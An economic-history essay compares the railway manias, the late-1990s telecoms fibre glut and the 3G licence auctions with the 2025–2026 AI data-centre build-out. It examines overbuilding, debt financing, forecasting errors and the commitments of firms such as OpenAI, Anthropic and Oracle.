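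Campbell and Turner measured this kind of competition by removing each stretch of line from the 1843 network in turn and calculating whether passengers could still make their journeys by rail. Passengers had no alternative rail route for 67 per cent of the stretches. By 1850, that share had fallen to 18 per cent for the same stretches.

Campbell and Turner estimated how much competition the established companies would have faced if they had neither merged nor built lines while others built the new ones. On average, they would have had no outside competitor on 46 per cent of their routes. With mergers alone the figure would have been 55 per cent, and with the mergers and building that actually took place it was 66 per cent. The companies most exposed to competition expanded the most, and in 1850 larger companies earned better returns than smaller ones. Campbell and Turner conclude that managers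 faced a prisoner's dilemma and had good reason to expand once others did.

This conclusion depends on how likely a rival is to build, as a hypothetical branch line shows. The branch would earn £2,000 a year but cost £10,000 a year in returns to its investors, so building it would lose the company £8,000 a year. If a rival built it instead, the company's main line would lose £12,000 a year. Building is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance that a rival would otherwise build is more than two in three.

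Campbell and Turner's comparison assumes that rivals would have built lines. *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain* (McCartney, 2024) disputes their account, arguing that established railways themselves began the expansion in 1843 and 1844. They paid for it by offering new shares to their existing shareholders, who made high returns from the offers and so supported further expansion. The new lines were unprofitable, and McCartney considers the strategy a major failure of management. On the York and North Midland, the older network returned 10.1 per cent in 1850, while the lines added during the Mania lost 0.3 per cent.

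The dates support McCartney's account of the start of the boom, when companies had fewer rivals to fear. By the autumn of 1845, the threat from rivals was real, with an estimated 1,263 new railways preparing proposals for Parliament. Larger companies earned better returns in 1850, but this does not settle the matter, because already profitable companies may have found it easier to grow.

### Lord Dalhousie's board

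For about a year from 1844, a government board tried to sort good railway schemes from bad. Lord Dalhousie led its five members, who worked within the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce. They examined proposed railways before Parliament did and reported on which competing lines would best serve the public. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Dalhousie told the House of Lords in February 1845 that these reports were only advice.

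The board soon drew criticism. It met in private, and some suspected its members of owning railway shares. Dalhousie replied that only one member had owned any, and that he had sold them before the board considered any schemes. The Spectator reported that in Kent the board preferred the established South-Eastern company to a group of new ventures. One MP, Mr Wallace, complained that such decisions protected monopolies and denied the public "a free trade in railway conveyance" (Hansard). Another MP asked whether committees of the House of Commons were to be the board's "mere puppets" (Hansard).

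In July 1845 the government ended the reports. Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade* records Dalhousie explaining that circumstances had changed and that the government had taken account of feeling in Parliament. He denied that the board had failed, saying that the Commons had decided on 151 of the schemes the board had examined and had departed from its opinion on only 15. But Campbell and Turner cite a later history, which says that Parliament ignored 35.5 per cent of the board's recommendations.

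The rush of new proposals came that autumn, but it is hard to say how many the board would have stopped. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, found that Parliament approved 49 per cent of the schemes it considered in 1845, when it had the board's advice, and the same share in 1846, when it did not. Because promoters brought 558 schemes in 1846, up from 249 the year before, the number of railway Acts passed still rose from 121 to 272.

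MPs also had private reasons to approve lines. They could not vote on railways in which they had an interest, but they could trade votes with colleagues. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, estimate that such trades accounted for nearly a quarter of the railway bills Parliament approved.

The economic historian Mark Casson argues that a stronger board could have prevented much of the waste. He designed a network of 13,000 miles that would have served Britain in 1914 about as well as the 20,000 miles it had. A board with the power to refuse schemes could have limited the total mileage, but Odlyzko doubts that it would have chosen anything like Casson's network. The board employed no railway engineers, and most people at the time wrongly expected railways to earn their money mainly from passengers travelling between large cities. Promoters of the Manchester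 and Leeds line expected an average journey of 31 miles, but the average in 1843 was 14.

### Were the investors irrational?

Railway companies estimated their future traffic by employing "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods on existing roads and canals. The method had worked very well in the 1830s, but it did not account for competition between railways, so two proposed lines could each count the same travellers as future customers.

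Odlyzko calculated that railway revenue would have had to rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by the early 1850s to pay the returns investors hoped for. That would have been more than a tenth of GDP and as much as the country paid in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Since anyone could have done this arithmetic, Odlyzko regards the Mania as a "collective hallucination".

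The £60 million figure exaggerates the error in one respect, because it assumes a far larger network than companies built. Odlyzko's later study gives figures per mile, though he warns that some of the expected figures are rough. The last row of the table is a further calculation, which assumes that running costs take a third of revenue in both cases.

| Britain in 1853 | Expected around 1845 | Actual |
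|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile | £23,000 | £38,900 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £3,000 | £2,530 |
| Return on the cost of construction | 8.7% | 4.3% |

The return would have been 7.3 per cent if revenue alone had fallen short and 5.1 per cent if costs alone had been higher than expected. By this calculation, investors lost more from underestimating the cost of building railways than from overestimating the revenue of each mile.

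Other research suggests that investors were more rational. *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’* compares railway shares with other shares in every week of the period and finds that dividends, growth and risk explain the prices of both equally well. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) finds that investors predicted short-term changes in dividends accurately but did not foresee later ones. *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices* (Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller) links the rise in railway shares to freer trade and other changes in government policy.

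Investors also had an encouraging precedent in the railway boom of the 1830s, which had looked just as wild but made money for its backers, as Odlyzko (2010) shows in *This time is different*. Anyone who had ignored the sceptics in the 1830s had some reason to ignore them again.

These findings are compatible with Odlyzko's. Share prices can reflect the next dividend correctly and still be far too high if nobody has considered how thousands of miles of new line will affect later dividends. Few investors can have expected the railways to earn £60 million in total revenue, because each was judging a particular railway. The mistake appears only when the forecasts for individual railways are added together, as with the competition neglect that Greenwood and Hanson found in shipping. Investors could have avoided it, since The Times and The Economist were both warning about the number of new lines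 by the autumn of 1845.

Pessimists, by contrast, underestimated how much traffic would grow. Most people expected a new line's traffic to level off within a year or two. When The Times predicted in 1849 that traffic would nearly double by 1875, a leading financial analyst dismissed the idea as "visionary", but railway revenue had doubled by 1857.

### America in 1873 and 1893

British railways could wait for this growth because most of them had relatively little debt. Their Acts usually limited borrowing to a third of their share capital. But some took on other fixed payments. When a large company took over a smaller one's line, it often guaranteed the smaller company's shareholders a dividend, which it owed even if the line earned less.

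Many American railways relied much more on bonds. The table shows why this matters, using a hypothetical railway that cost $10 million. Its owners expect it to earn $800,000 a year after running costs, but at first it earns only half that. It pays 7 per cent interest on its debt.

| How the railway raised the money | Interest due each year | Left if earnings are as expected | Left if earnings are half |
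|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | None | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| One quarter debt | $175,000 | $625,000 | $225,000 |
| Four fifths debt | $560,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 short |

The first two railways cut their dividends, while the third defaults, even though all three have the same track and the same traffic.

The Northern Pacific Railway was building a line from the Great Lakes to the Pacific through sparsely populated country, so it needed money long before it could expect much traffic. The banker Jay Cooke, famous for selling government bonds during the Civil War, agreed to sell the railway's bonds. When sales slowed, his bank lent the railway money to continue building. The bank ran out of cash and closed on 18 September 1873. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from other banks, about 100 of which suspended payments, and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days.

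The Northern Pacific was one of many railways that went bankrupt. A commonly repeated count is 89 of the country's 364, about a quarter. With lenders unwilling to buy more bonds, construction fell from more than 7,000 miles in 1871 to fewer than 2,000 in 1875. The crisis also had other causes. Vienna's stock market had crashed in May 1873, and European investors had become less willing to lend to America.

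A bankrupt railway usually kept running. A court appointed a receiver to manage it and suspended interest payments while creditors negotiated. In the reorganisation that followed, bondholders often had to accept lower interest or exchange their bonds for shares. Receivership limited the harm to passengers and farmers, but it also kept surplus capacity in service, and a railway that had stopped paying interest could charge less than a solvent competitor.

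American railways also built lines to take traffic from one another. In the early 1880s promoters built the West Shore line across the Hudson River from the New York Central's tracks. The two railways fought a price war, the West Shore went bankrupt in 1884, and the New York Central leased it the following year.

The failures of 1893 were larger. The Philadelphia and Reading went into receivership in February, and the Erie, the Northern Pacific (for the second time), the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe followed later that year. By June 1894 receivers were running 192 railways, according to the federal railway regulator. These had about 41,000 miles of line, 23 per cent of the national total, and about a quarter of all railway capital. More than 500 banks failed or suspended payments in 1893, and by one widely used estimate unemployment stayed above 10 per cent from 1894 to 1898.

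Overbuilding caused only part of this. Investors also feared that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold, and most of the big railway failures came after the panic had started. A recession reduced traffic and made it harder to replace old bonds with new ones, so the slump partly caused the railway failures, which then made it worse.

Britain's railway boom of the 1860s also showed the risks of debt. Odlyzko (2022) found in *The railway mania of the 1860s* that it added about as much mileage as the boom of the 1840s, but was financed through opaque arrangements that he compares to those behind the 2008 crisis. When the London finance house Overend, Gurney failed in 1866, the London, Chatham and Dover Railway also became insolvent.

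### Which links hold, and who gained

The railways are good evidence that companies can commit themselves years before they know what they will earn, and that the revenue can come too late for the people who paid. Rivals also built lines that lost money, though Campbell and Turner's dispute with McCartney leaves open how much of this was self-defence. The railways are weaker evidence of risk-shifting. British shareholders were spending mostly their own money and still paid for too many lines, so misjudged demand explains the overbuilding there better than reckless use of lenders' money does.

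Late revenue led to widespread default among American railways, which owed fixed interest and had borrowed from banks, but not among British railways in the 1840s. Two famous disasters are not enough to estimate how often railway booms end badly.

Passengers gained most clearly. Between 1843 and 1850, 238 British districts with 6.2 million inhabitants got their first railway station, and established companies cut their average third-class fare by a quarter. Contractors and lawyers had done well during the boom. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked three historians of bubbles whether the network had justified the investors' losses, and their answers were less positive than popular accounts. Robert Stephenson, the period's most eminent railway engineer, eventually estimated that about 25 per cent of the cost had been wasted.

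Later investors gained too. Those who bought British railway shares at the end of 1849 paid the lowest prices of the second half of the century, and traffic was about to double. In America, the Northern Pacific's bondholders exchanged their bonds for shares after its first bankruptcy. This removed most of the company's debt, and it then raised new money and completed its line to the Pacific in 1883, ten years after Cooke's bank closed.

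## The telecoms boom of 1996 to 2001

In the late 1990s, American companies buried fibre-optic cable across the country, some of it beside the railways. Like the Northern Pacific, they borrowed much of the money at fixed interest long before they had the customers they needed to repay it. They expected internet traffic to fill the cables. Traffic grew faster than on any earlier communications network, but far more slowly than most of the industry believed.

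### Many networks at once

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let American local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter each other's markets. It also required the established local companies to rent parts of their networks to newcomers at regulated prices. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, trace the boom to changes in regulation and technology, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

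Companies often built in the same places. In Washington, according to a consultant quoted in Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, each company laid fibre "next to what was put there last month" until the mayor imposed a moratorium on digging. *Irrational Exuberance*, published in strategy+business, describes the same duplication in long-distance networks, then in local ones, and later in wireless.

There were fewer separate trenches than the companies' maps showed, because firms also leased or swapped capacity on one another's routes. Hogendorn (2006), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, separated the routes each company owned from those it shared, and found signs of excessive entry only when counting shared routes. But companies that shared a trench still competed for the same customers, and this competition was enough to push prices down.

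New equipment added far more capacity than laying new fibre did, because it let a single strand carry dozens of beams of light in different colours, each with its own data. By a widely repeated estimate, the amount of fibre grew fivefold between 1998 and 2001 and the capacity of each strand grew a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew 500-fold, while demand only quadrupled. The 500-fold figure assumes that every strand had the best equipment. Owners did not install that much, but they could add more whenever demand picked up, so no shortage was likely to last.

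Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom* blames the bust on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, for drawing too many firms into the market by giving them cheap access to existing networks. This explanation best fits the local newcomers. It explains less about long-distance fibre, where competition was already well established, or about the undersea cable businesses that failed at the same time.

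### A doubling every hundred days

In the late 1990s people in the industry commonly said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), checked this against traffic at the points where networks exchange data, figures from individual carriers, and an estimate of what home users could download. Traffic had grown about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, when the public first took up the web, but had only about doubled in 1997.

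In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found that traffic had continued to double each year. At that rate it would grow about eightfold in three years, whereas doubling every 100 days would multiply it by nearly 2,000. A company that planned on the faster rate would have expected about 250 times the actual traffic after three years. The table applies the faster rate to the midpoint of Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate for 1997.

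| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 3,250 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 41,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 512,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 6.4 million |

The estimates are rough because most carriers kept their figures private, but even the lowest estimate for 1997 and the highest for 2000 imply only 14-fold growth. If traffic had doubled each year, it would not have reached the level forecast for the end of 2000 until the end of 2008. Carriers could have broken even with less traffic, but few could have afforded to wait even half that long.

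Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have had to average about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

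Forecasters' second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole network. Voice calls still made up most long-distance traffic in 1997 and were growing by less than 10 per cent a year. By Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, voice and internet traffic together did not quite double between 1997 and 2000.

Internet traffic also brought in little money for its volume. In 2000, American mobile phones produced less than a tenth as much traffic as the internet but brought in more than twice as much revenue. According to Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, the price of long-distance capacity fell by an average of 65 per cent in each of two years. At that rate, a carrier whose traffic doubled each year would have lost half its revenue in two years.

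### How people came to believe it

The claim came from UUNet, which ran one of the largest internet networks and belonged to the telephone company WorldCom. Dreazen found the first formal mention in a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated near the beginning that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". It described this as UUNet's estimate only several pages later. The Associated Press then reported that "the government said" it. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both the Commerce Department and the FCC.

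Odlyzko (2010) explained in a message to a mailing list for network engineers that when UUNet's executives talked about growth, they had usually meant the capacity of their own network, but listeners took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, another engineer asked John Sidgmore of WorldCom about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the difference. This confusion makes deliberate deception less likely at the start, but it does not excuse UUNet's chief operating officer, who was still telling the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

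On the same mailing list, in *off-topic*, Odlyzko summarised what its members remembered. Newcomers at small companies had often believed the claim because their own traffic was growing very fast. Veterans at large networks had stopped believing it by the late 1990s but kept quiet, some out of loyalty to colleagues. The internet company Genuity feared that if it published its slower growth, people would think it was losing customers. Others found the claim useful for getting a bigger budget.

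Odlyzko worked at AT&T, whose internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At a meeting in late 2000, he persuaded its managers that traffic was only about doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was rising, but many at the meeting seemed disappointed. They had been asking for more money on the grounds that AT&T's share was shrinking.

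A shortage had also made the claim look true. Equipment makers and local telephone companies could not keep up with the surge of 1995 and 1996, which helped slow traffic in 1997. Carriers then added capacity very quickly, which was easy to mistake for growth in demand.

Others thought the exact rate hardly mattered, because customers would use whatever capacity they could get. Jack Grubman, an influential analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic that always fills up. Coffman and Odlyzko tested this idea on JANET, the network of British universities, which doubled the capacity of its link to America in May 1998. Its press release reported brisk use of the new capacity, but traffic rose by less than a third, and the link went from more than half full to about a third full. Traffic on a similar Swiss link grew by about 88 per cent a year for nearly five years, regardless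 of when its owner added capacity.

### Bonds and loans from suppliers

New carriers raised much of their money by selling high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Many of these bonds required no cash interest for the first five years, which gave carriers time to find customers while the unpaid interest was added to their debt. If a hypothetical carrier raised $500 million this way at 12 per cent, it would owe $881 million after five years, and then $106 million a year in interest. Many carriers failed before the five years were up, because they needed to borrow again to finish their networks.

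Equipment makers also lent to their customers. Some of the boom's most reckless lenders were industrial companies rather than banks, according to Peterson in *Vendor finance*. The best-known case is Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment. When Martina Hund-Mejean became its treasurer, she found that the sales staff had sidelined the finance department, ignoring warnings about customers' credit and using Lucent's loans to close sales, according to Treasury & Risk (2002). Lucent used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000.

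Lucent had committed to lend its customers up to $6.7 billion, according to its filing for 2000, as quoted in the *Lucent Technologies Research Report*. This was the most they could borrow rather than what they owed. Many accounts say that Lucent lent $8.1 billion, but that figure appears to include other lenders' loans that Lucent had agreed to guarantee. Lucent set aside $3.5 billion in 2001 and 2002 for customers who might not pay.

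Its Canadian competitor Nortel had $4.1 billion of such commitments at the end of 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. One was a $150 million credit line to NETtel, a small carrier that went bankrupt that October. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, so Nortel could have recovered at most 14 per cent of the loan if NETtel had drawn all of it.

A supplier can lose heavily on sales it finances, even if it reports a profit on each one. Suppose it lends a carrier $100 million to buy equipment that cost $60 million to make, and reports a $40 million profit. If the carrier fails before paying anything and the supplier recovers 14 per cent of the loan, the supplier loses the customer and $46 million in cash. Circular financing exposes AI chip makers to the same kind of loss.

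### Swaps and fraud

As sales slowed, some carriers swapped capacity. A swap could be useful if each company needed a route the other had. CRN's *Qwest Communications Restates Nearly $1B in Revenue* explains that it could also inflate revenue, because a company could record its sale at once but spread the cost of its purchase over many years.

For example, two carriers might sell each other $100 million of capacity with a 20-year life. Each would report $100 million of revenue and $5 million of cost in the first year, a profit of $95 million, though neither had gained any money.

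The House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002), shows the extent of these swaps at the two companies. Global Crossing, which owned undersea and long-distance cables, reported $720 million from the sales side of swaps in the first half of 2001. One of its managers had already written that she worried about "buying something we don't really need to trade for the revenue". The company ended up with about $1 billion of other companies' capacity that it could not afford to connect to its own network. Qwest reported more than $1 billion of capacity sales in 2001, over two thirds of which were swaps. Some of its staff made side agreements that would have changed the accounting, and hid them from the accountants. Qwest later withdrew about $950 million of revenue.

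WorldCom's fraud was larger and simpler. The company recorded everyday costs, such as fees for using other companies' lines, as long-term investments, which made it look profitable. Estimates of the fraud's size rose from $3.9 billion in June 2002 to about $11 billion as investigators found more.

Fraud does not explain why the industry built too much. Companies planned most of their networks before 2000. Most of the swaps and much of WorldCom's false accounting came later, when executives were trying to hide disappointing sales. Carriers that faced no comparable accusations, such as 360networks and XO, also went bankrupt. But fraud probably made the damage worse. It kept money flowing to failing companies. In 2003 the lawyer and economist Gregory Sidak argued that WorldCom's false figures had also misled its competitors into investing too much.

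### Defaults and losses

The telecoms industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and its shares lost $4 trillion of value, according to Noam (2006). Capital investment fell by half, research shrank, and the industry did not stabilise until 2004. The debt figure includes what healthy companies owed, so it is much larger than the amount in default.

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The $54 billion that the hearing's chairman said its investors had lost was roughly the peak value of its shares, far more than investors had ever paid into the company. WorldCom, with about $41 billion of debt, filed in July in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

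Lenders recovered unusually little. Edward Altman and colleagues found in 2005 that American high-yield bonds from all industries that defaulted in 2001 and 2002 were worth about 25 cents on the dollar just after default, compared with around 40 cents in more normal years. WorldCom's main bondholders eventually received about 36 cents, mostly in new bonds and shares. Global Crossing had borrowed about $12 billion, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5 per cent of what remained of the company for $250 million.

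Dreazen reported that only 2.7 per cent of American fibre was in use in 2002. That figure is a poor measure of waste. A company that lights one strand in five, and uses an eighth of the possible beams on each, uses 2.5 per cent of its potential capacity but a fifth of its strands. Laying spare strands can also be sensible, because most of the cost is digging. If a trench costs $60,000 a mile and each strand $250, laying 96 strands instead of 12 costs another $21,000 but saves $81,000 if the company would otherwise have to dig again and lay them later. The extra strands are worth buying if the chance of needing them is more than about one in four. The fall in prices is better evidence of excess capacity.

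Suppliers suffered along with their customers. Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its workforce from 153,000 to 29,800, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Part of that fall came from Lucent splitting off whole divisions as separate companies.

Some companies survived the same mistake. James Crowe of Level 3 had told analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and the company's shares lost more than 95 per cent of their value. But investors led by Warren Buffett put $500 million into Level 3 in 2002, and it began buying weaker rivals. Carriers that went through bankruptcy came out with little debt and could undercut those still paying interest, as bankrupt American railways had done.

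The bust did not cause a banking crisis. The American recession of 2001 was mild, partly because shareholders and bond investors around the world had absorbed much of the loss.

### Europe's 3G auctions

European mobile companies overextended themselves in 2000 by buying licences for third-generation (3G) networks, which would bring the internet to mobile phones. They had built almost none of these networks yet. Governments auctioned only a few licences in each country, and a company without one risked falling behind. Britain raised £22.5 billion from five licences in April, and Germany raised about €51 billion from six in August.

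Rivalry raised the price in the German auction. After one of the seven bidders dropped out, the remaining six could have ended the auction at roughly two thirds of the final total, with the same division of licences. They kept bidding, apparently because some hoped to force out another competitor.

The companies had to pay long before they could earn anything from 3G. The first British network opened in March 2003 with few suitable phones, and most customers had little use for mobile data until smartphones spread several years later. One German operator, owned by Spain's Telefónica and Finland's Sonera, gave up in 2002 after paying about €8.4 billion for its licence.

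A delay is especially costly when a licence has a fixed end date. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a 20-year licence that was expected to earn the same amount each year is worth 37 per cent less if the income starts four years late.

Most of the big companies could cover this from their existing businesses, but not comfortably. BT sold assets, raised £5.9 billion from its shareholders and split off its mobile business. France Télécom, which had also borrowed heavily to buy other companies, owed nearly €70 billion in 2002 and needed help from the French state.

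For society, the auctions were much less wasteful than surplus cable, because the money went to governments, which could spend it on something else.

### Is the leftover infrastructure worth the cost?

Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), argues that major technologies tend to spread in two stages. Investors first pour money into a new technology and build more infrastructure than anyone can yet use. After a crash, other businesses learn to use the leftover infrastructure, and the benefits reach the rest of the economy. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that nobody can know in advance which uses of a technology will succeed, so somebody has to pay for a lot of failures, and speculators will do so when careful investors would not. He thinks speculative bubbles do much less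 harm when they stay in the financial markets and out of the banks.

Tyco spent more than $2 billion on a network of undersea cables and agreed in 2004 to sell it to an Indian company for $130 million. The new owner could make a profit while charging far less than Tyco would have needed to. Cheap long-distance capacity later helped companies offer online video and run offices in India for American customers. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko had expected supply and demand to roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling.

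However, companies would probably have built much of the network anyway, only later. If a $100 million cable stands idle for eight years, its owner could instead have invested $54 million at 8 per cent a year and had enough to build it when customers needed it. Better equipment might have made it cheaper still by then. Much of the fibre also ran between cities, which did nothing to speed up the slow connections most households still had in 2001. The bust then made it harder to raise money for faster household connections.

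Perez and Janeway can show that useful things followed a bubble, but not that the bubble was necessary. Even a useful bubble can do a lot of harm. In *Bubbles are REALLY evil* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow calls every bubble terrible but says some leave something worth salvaging. He contrasts WorldCom with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

If customers arrive late, the value left to salvage depends on how long the assets last. The table shows the share of the original value that remains, assuming that fibre lasts 30 years and AI chips five, and that both lose value evenly. The last column also assumes that chips and other computing hardware make up two thirds of the cost of an AI campus, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimated, and that the rest lasts 30 years.

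| Delay | Fibre | AI chips | Whole AI campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 80% | 86% |
| 2 years | 93% | 60% | 71% |
| 5 years | 83% | None | 28% |

Five years is an assumption, since estimates of how long chips stay useful differ. Even in telecoms, the lasers and switches aged much faster than the fibre, and later owners had to replace them. That was a reasonable price for using a cable already in the ground, but the owner of an AI campus would have to replace the chips, which are its most expensive part. Unused fibre also costs little to keep, while chips are useful only if someone pays for the electricity to run them.

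An AI bust could still leave behind buildings, power lines and grid connections, which are scarce and would last for decades. Researchers and small companies might get a few years of cheap computing from the chips. They could also keep using any models that developers had released for public download, because a trained model does not wear out with the chips that produced it.

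## The AI build-out in 2025 and 2026

The first prominent case of late revenue in the build-out came in early December 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier and almost a fifth below its forecast for the last quarter, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026). If OpenAI had planned to double its revenue each year, this shortfall would put it nearly four months behind. Shares in Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, fell more than 9 per cent on 4 December and had lost half their value since the start of the year, according to 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026).

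A few months' delay matters little to Google but could matter a great deal to a company that has borrowed to build data centres for OpenAI.

### What each company owes and earns

The table compares the hyperscalers, Oracle, two AI labs and a neocloud. Oracle is a long-established business-software company that has borrowed heavily to expand in cloud computing. Most of Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for a planned public share sale, as reported in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and from an amended version described in AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). CoreWeave's figures come from its third-quarter results. OpenAI does not publish accounts, so its figures come from press reports.

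| Company | Planned or promised spending | Revenue | Cash flow after investment | Debt | If demand is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Nearly $700 billion of capex expected in 2026 | Google's cloud revenue up 82 per cent in a year | About $200 billion left over at the four largest in 2025 | About $800 billion at ten companies | They own idle data centres but can pay for them from other profits |
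| Oracle | Must build enough to fill $638 billion of orders | About $67 billion forecast for the year to May 2026 | Negative | More than $100 billion | It owes interest and rent even if OpenAI pays late |
| OpenAI | $750 billion to $856 billion on computing by 2030 | $50 billion a year, flat for two months | Expects to use up $278 billion | Partners have borrowed almost $100 billion on its behalf | It owes cloud companies for capacity they have delivered |
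| Anthropic | $900.9 billion, some of it due as late as 2045 | $17 billion in the third quarter, up 47 per cent in three months | $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 | Mainly notes that convert into shares | It owes at least $441 billion under contracts it cannot cancel |
| CoreWeave | $37 billion to $39 billion of capex in 2026 | $3.7 billion in the third quarter, up 168 per cent in a year | Minus $7.5 billion in the third quarter | Interest of $846 million a quarter | It owes lenders and landlords even if its customers fail |

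The columns are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's $900.9 billion consists of contracts, some of them conditional, while OpenAI's figure is a plan that includes computing the company has not yet ordered.

The hyperscalers are in by far the strongest position. In their financial years that ended in 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta generated about $556 billion of operating cash and spent about $357 billion on capex. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, says these companies pay for their data centres out of operating cash. That was clearly true in 2025. But $700 billion of capex is about a quarter more than the operating cash they generated that year, so it could remain true only if that cash has grown by at least as much. The BIS has already found some of them borrowing to cover the difference. The four can cut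 the next year's capex if demand is weak, which would protect them but hurt their suppliers.

Oracle has less financial slack. Darth Sahara (2026) compared Oracle's $638 billion of orders with a "loss" of $23.7 billion in *Кредитный риск Oracle вырос до максимума почти 18 лет*. Oracle has been reporting profits, so the "loss" is probably the amount by which its investment exceeded the cash its business generated.

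### OpenAI's changing plans

In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company gave investors a figure of about $600 billion. By July it had raised its projection to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

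The table converts these totals into yearly averages, assuming that the three later figures all cover the five years from 2026 to 2030.

| Date | Total | Years covered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 8 | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 5 | $120 billion |
| July 2026, Hess | $750 billion | 5 | $150 billion |
| July 2026, Stan | $856 billion | 5 | $171 billion |

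Part of the apparent retreat from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion came from counting fewer years. By July the yearly average was almost back to its original level.

OpenAI's backers were reducing their support. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). It also scaled back the guarantee it had discussed for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio. In October OpenAI cut the target for a new funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). Even the original target would have covered about a ninth of the $278 billion that OpenAI expects to use up.

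OpenAI's contracts matter more than spending plans because contracts are harder to cut. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. OpenAI has also extended its contract with Amazon to eight years and $138 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足* (2026). Together, the two contracts average about $77 billion a year, or 1.5 times OpenAI's current revenue.

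OpenAI does not owe all of that yet. Most of the capacity it has ordered from Oracle is still under development. If payment starts at delivery, construction delays would give OpenAI's revenue more time to grow, at Oracle's expense. OpenAI could also renegotiate, as customers in trouble usually do. But unless it finds new money or better terms, it can meet these payments only if its revenue grows quickly and soon. Of the two labs, OpenAI better fits the description of an overextended company.

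### Testing Anthropic's caution

Amodei has presented Anthropic as the careful buyer, yet its commitments are about eleven times its yearly revenue. In one of the largest deals, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The IMF has reviewed this kind of circular financing. An announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, shows that $15 billion of one Anthropic funding round came from hyperscalers.

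Tully found that 70 per cent of Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts by value, $441 billion out of $630 billion, were non-cancellable. According to Kahn, its customers had made firm commitments to only about $10.8 billion of future spending, and about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

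The timing of the payments makes the total less alarming. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, less than the $81 billion annual rate its revenue had already reached in November 2026. The larger payments that follow are a harder test. AdValorem reports that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of its commitments by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year leaves about $375 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $115 billion a year.

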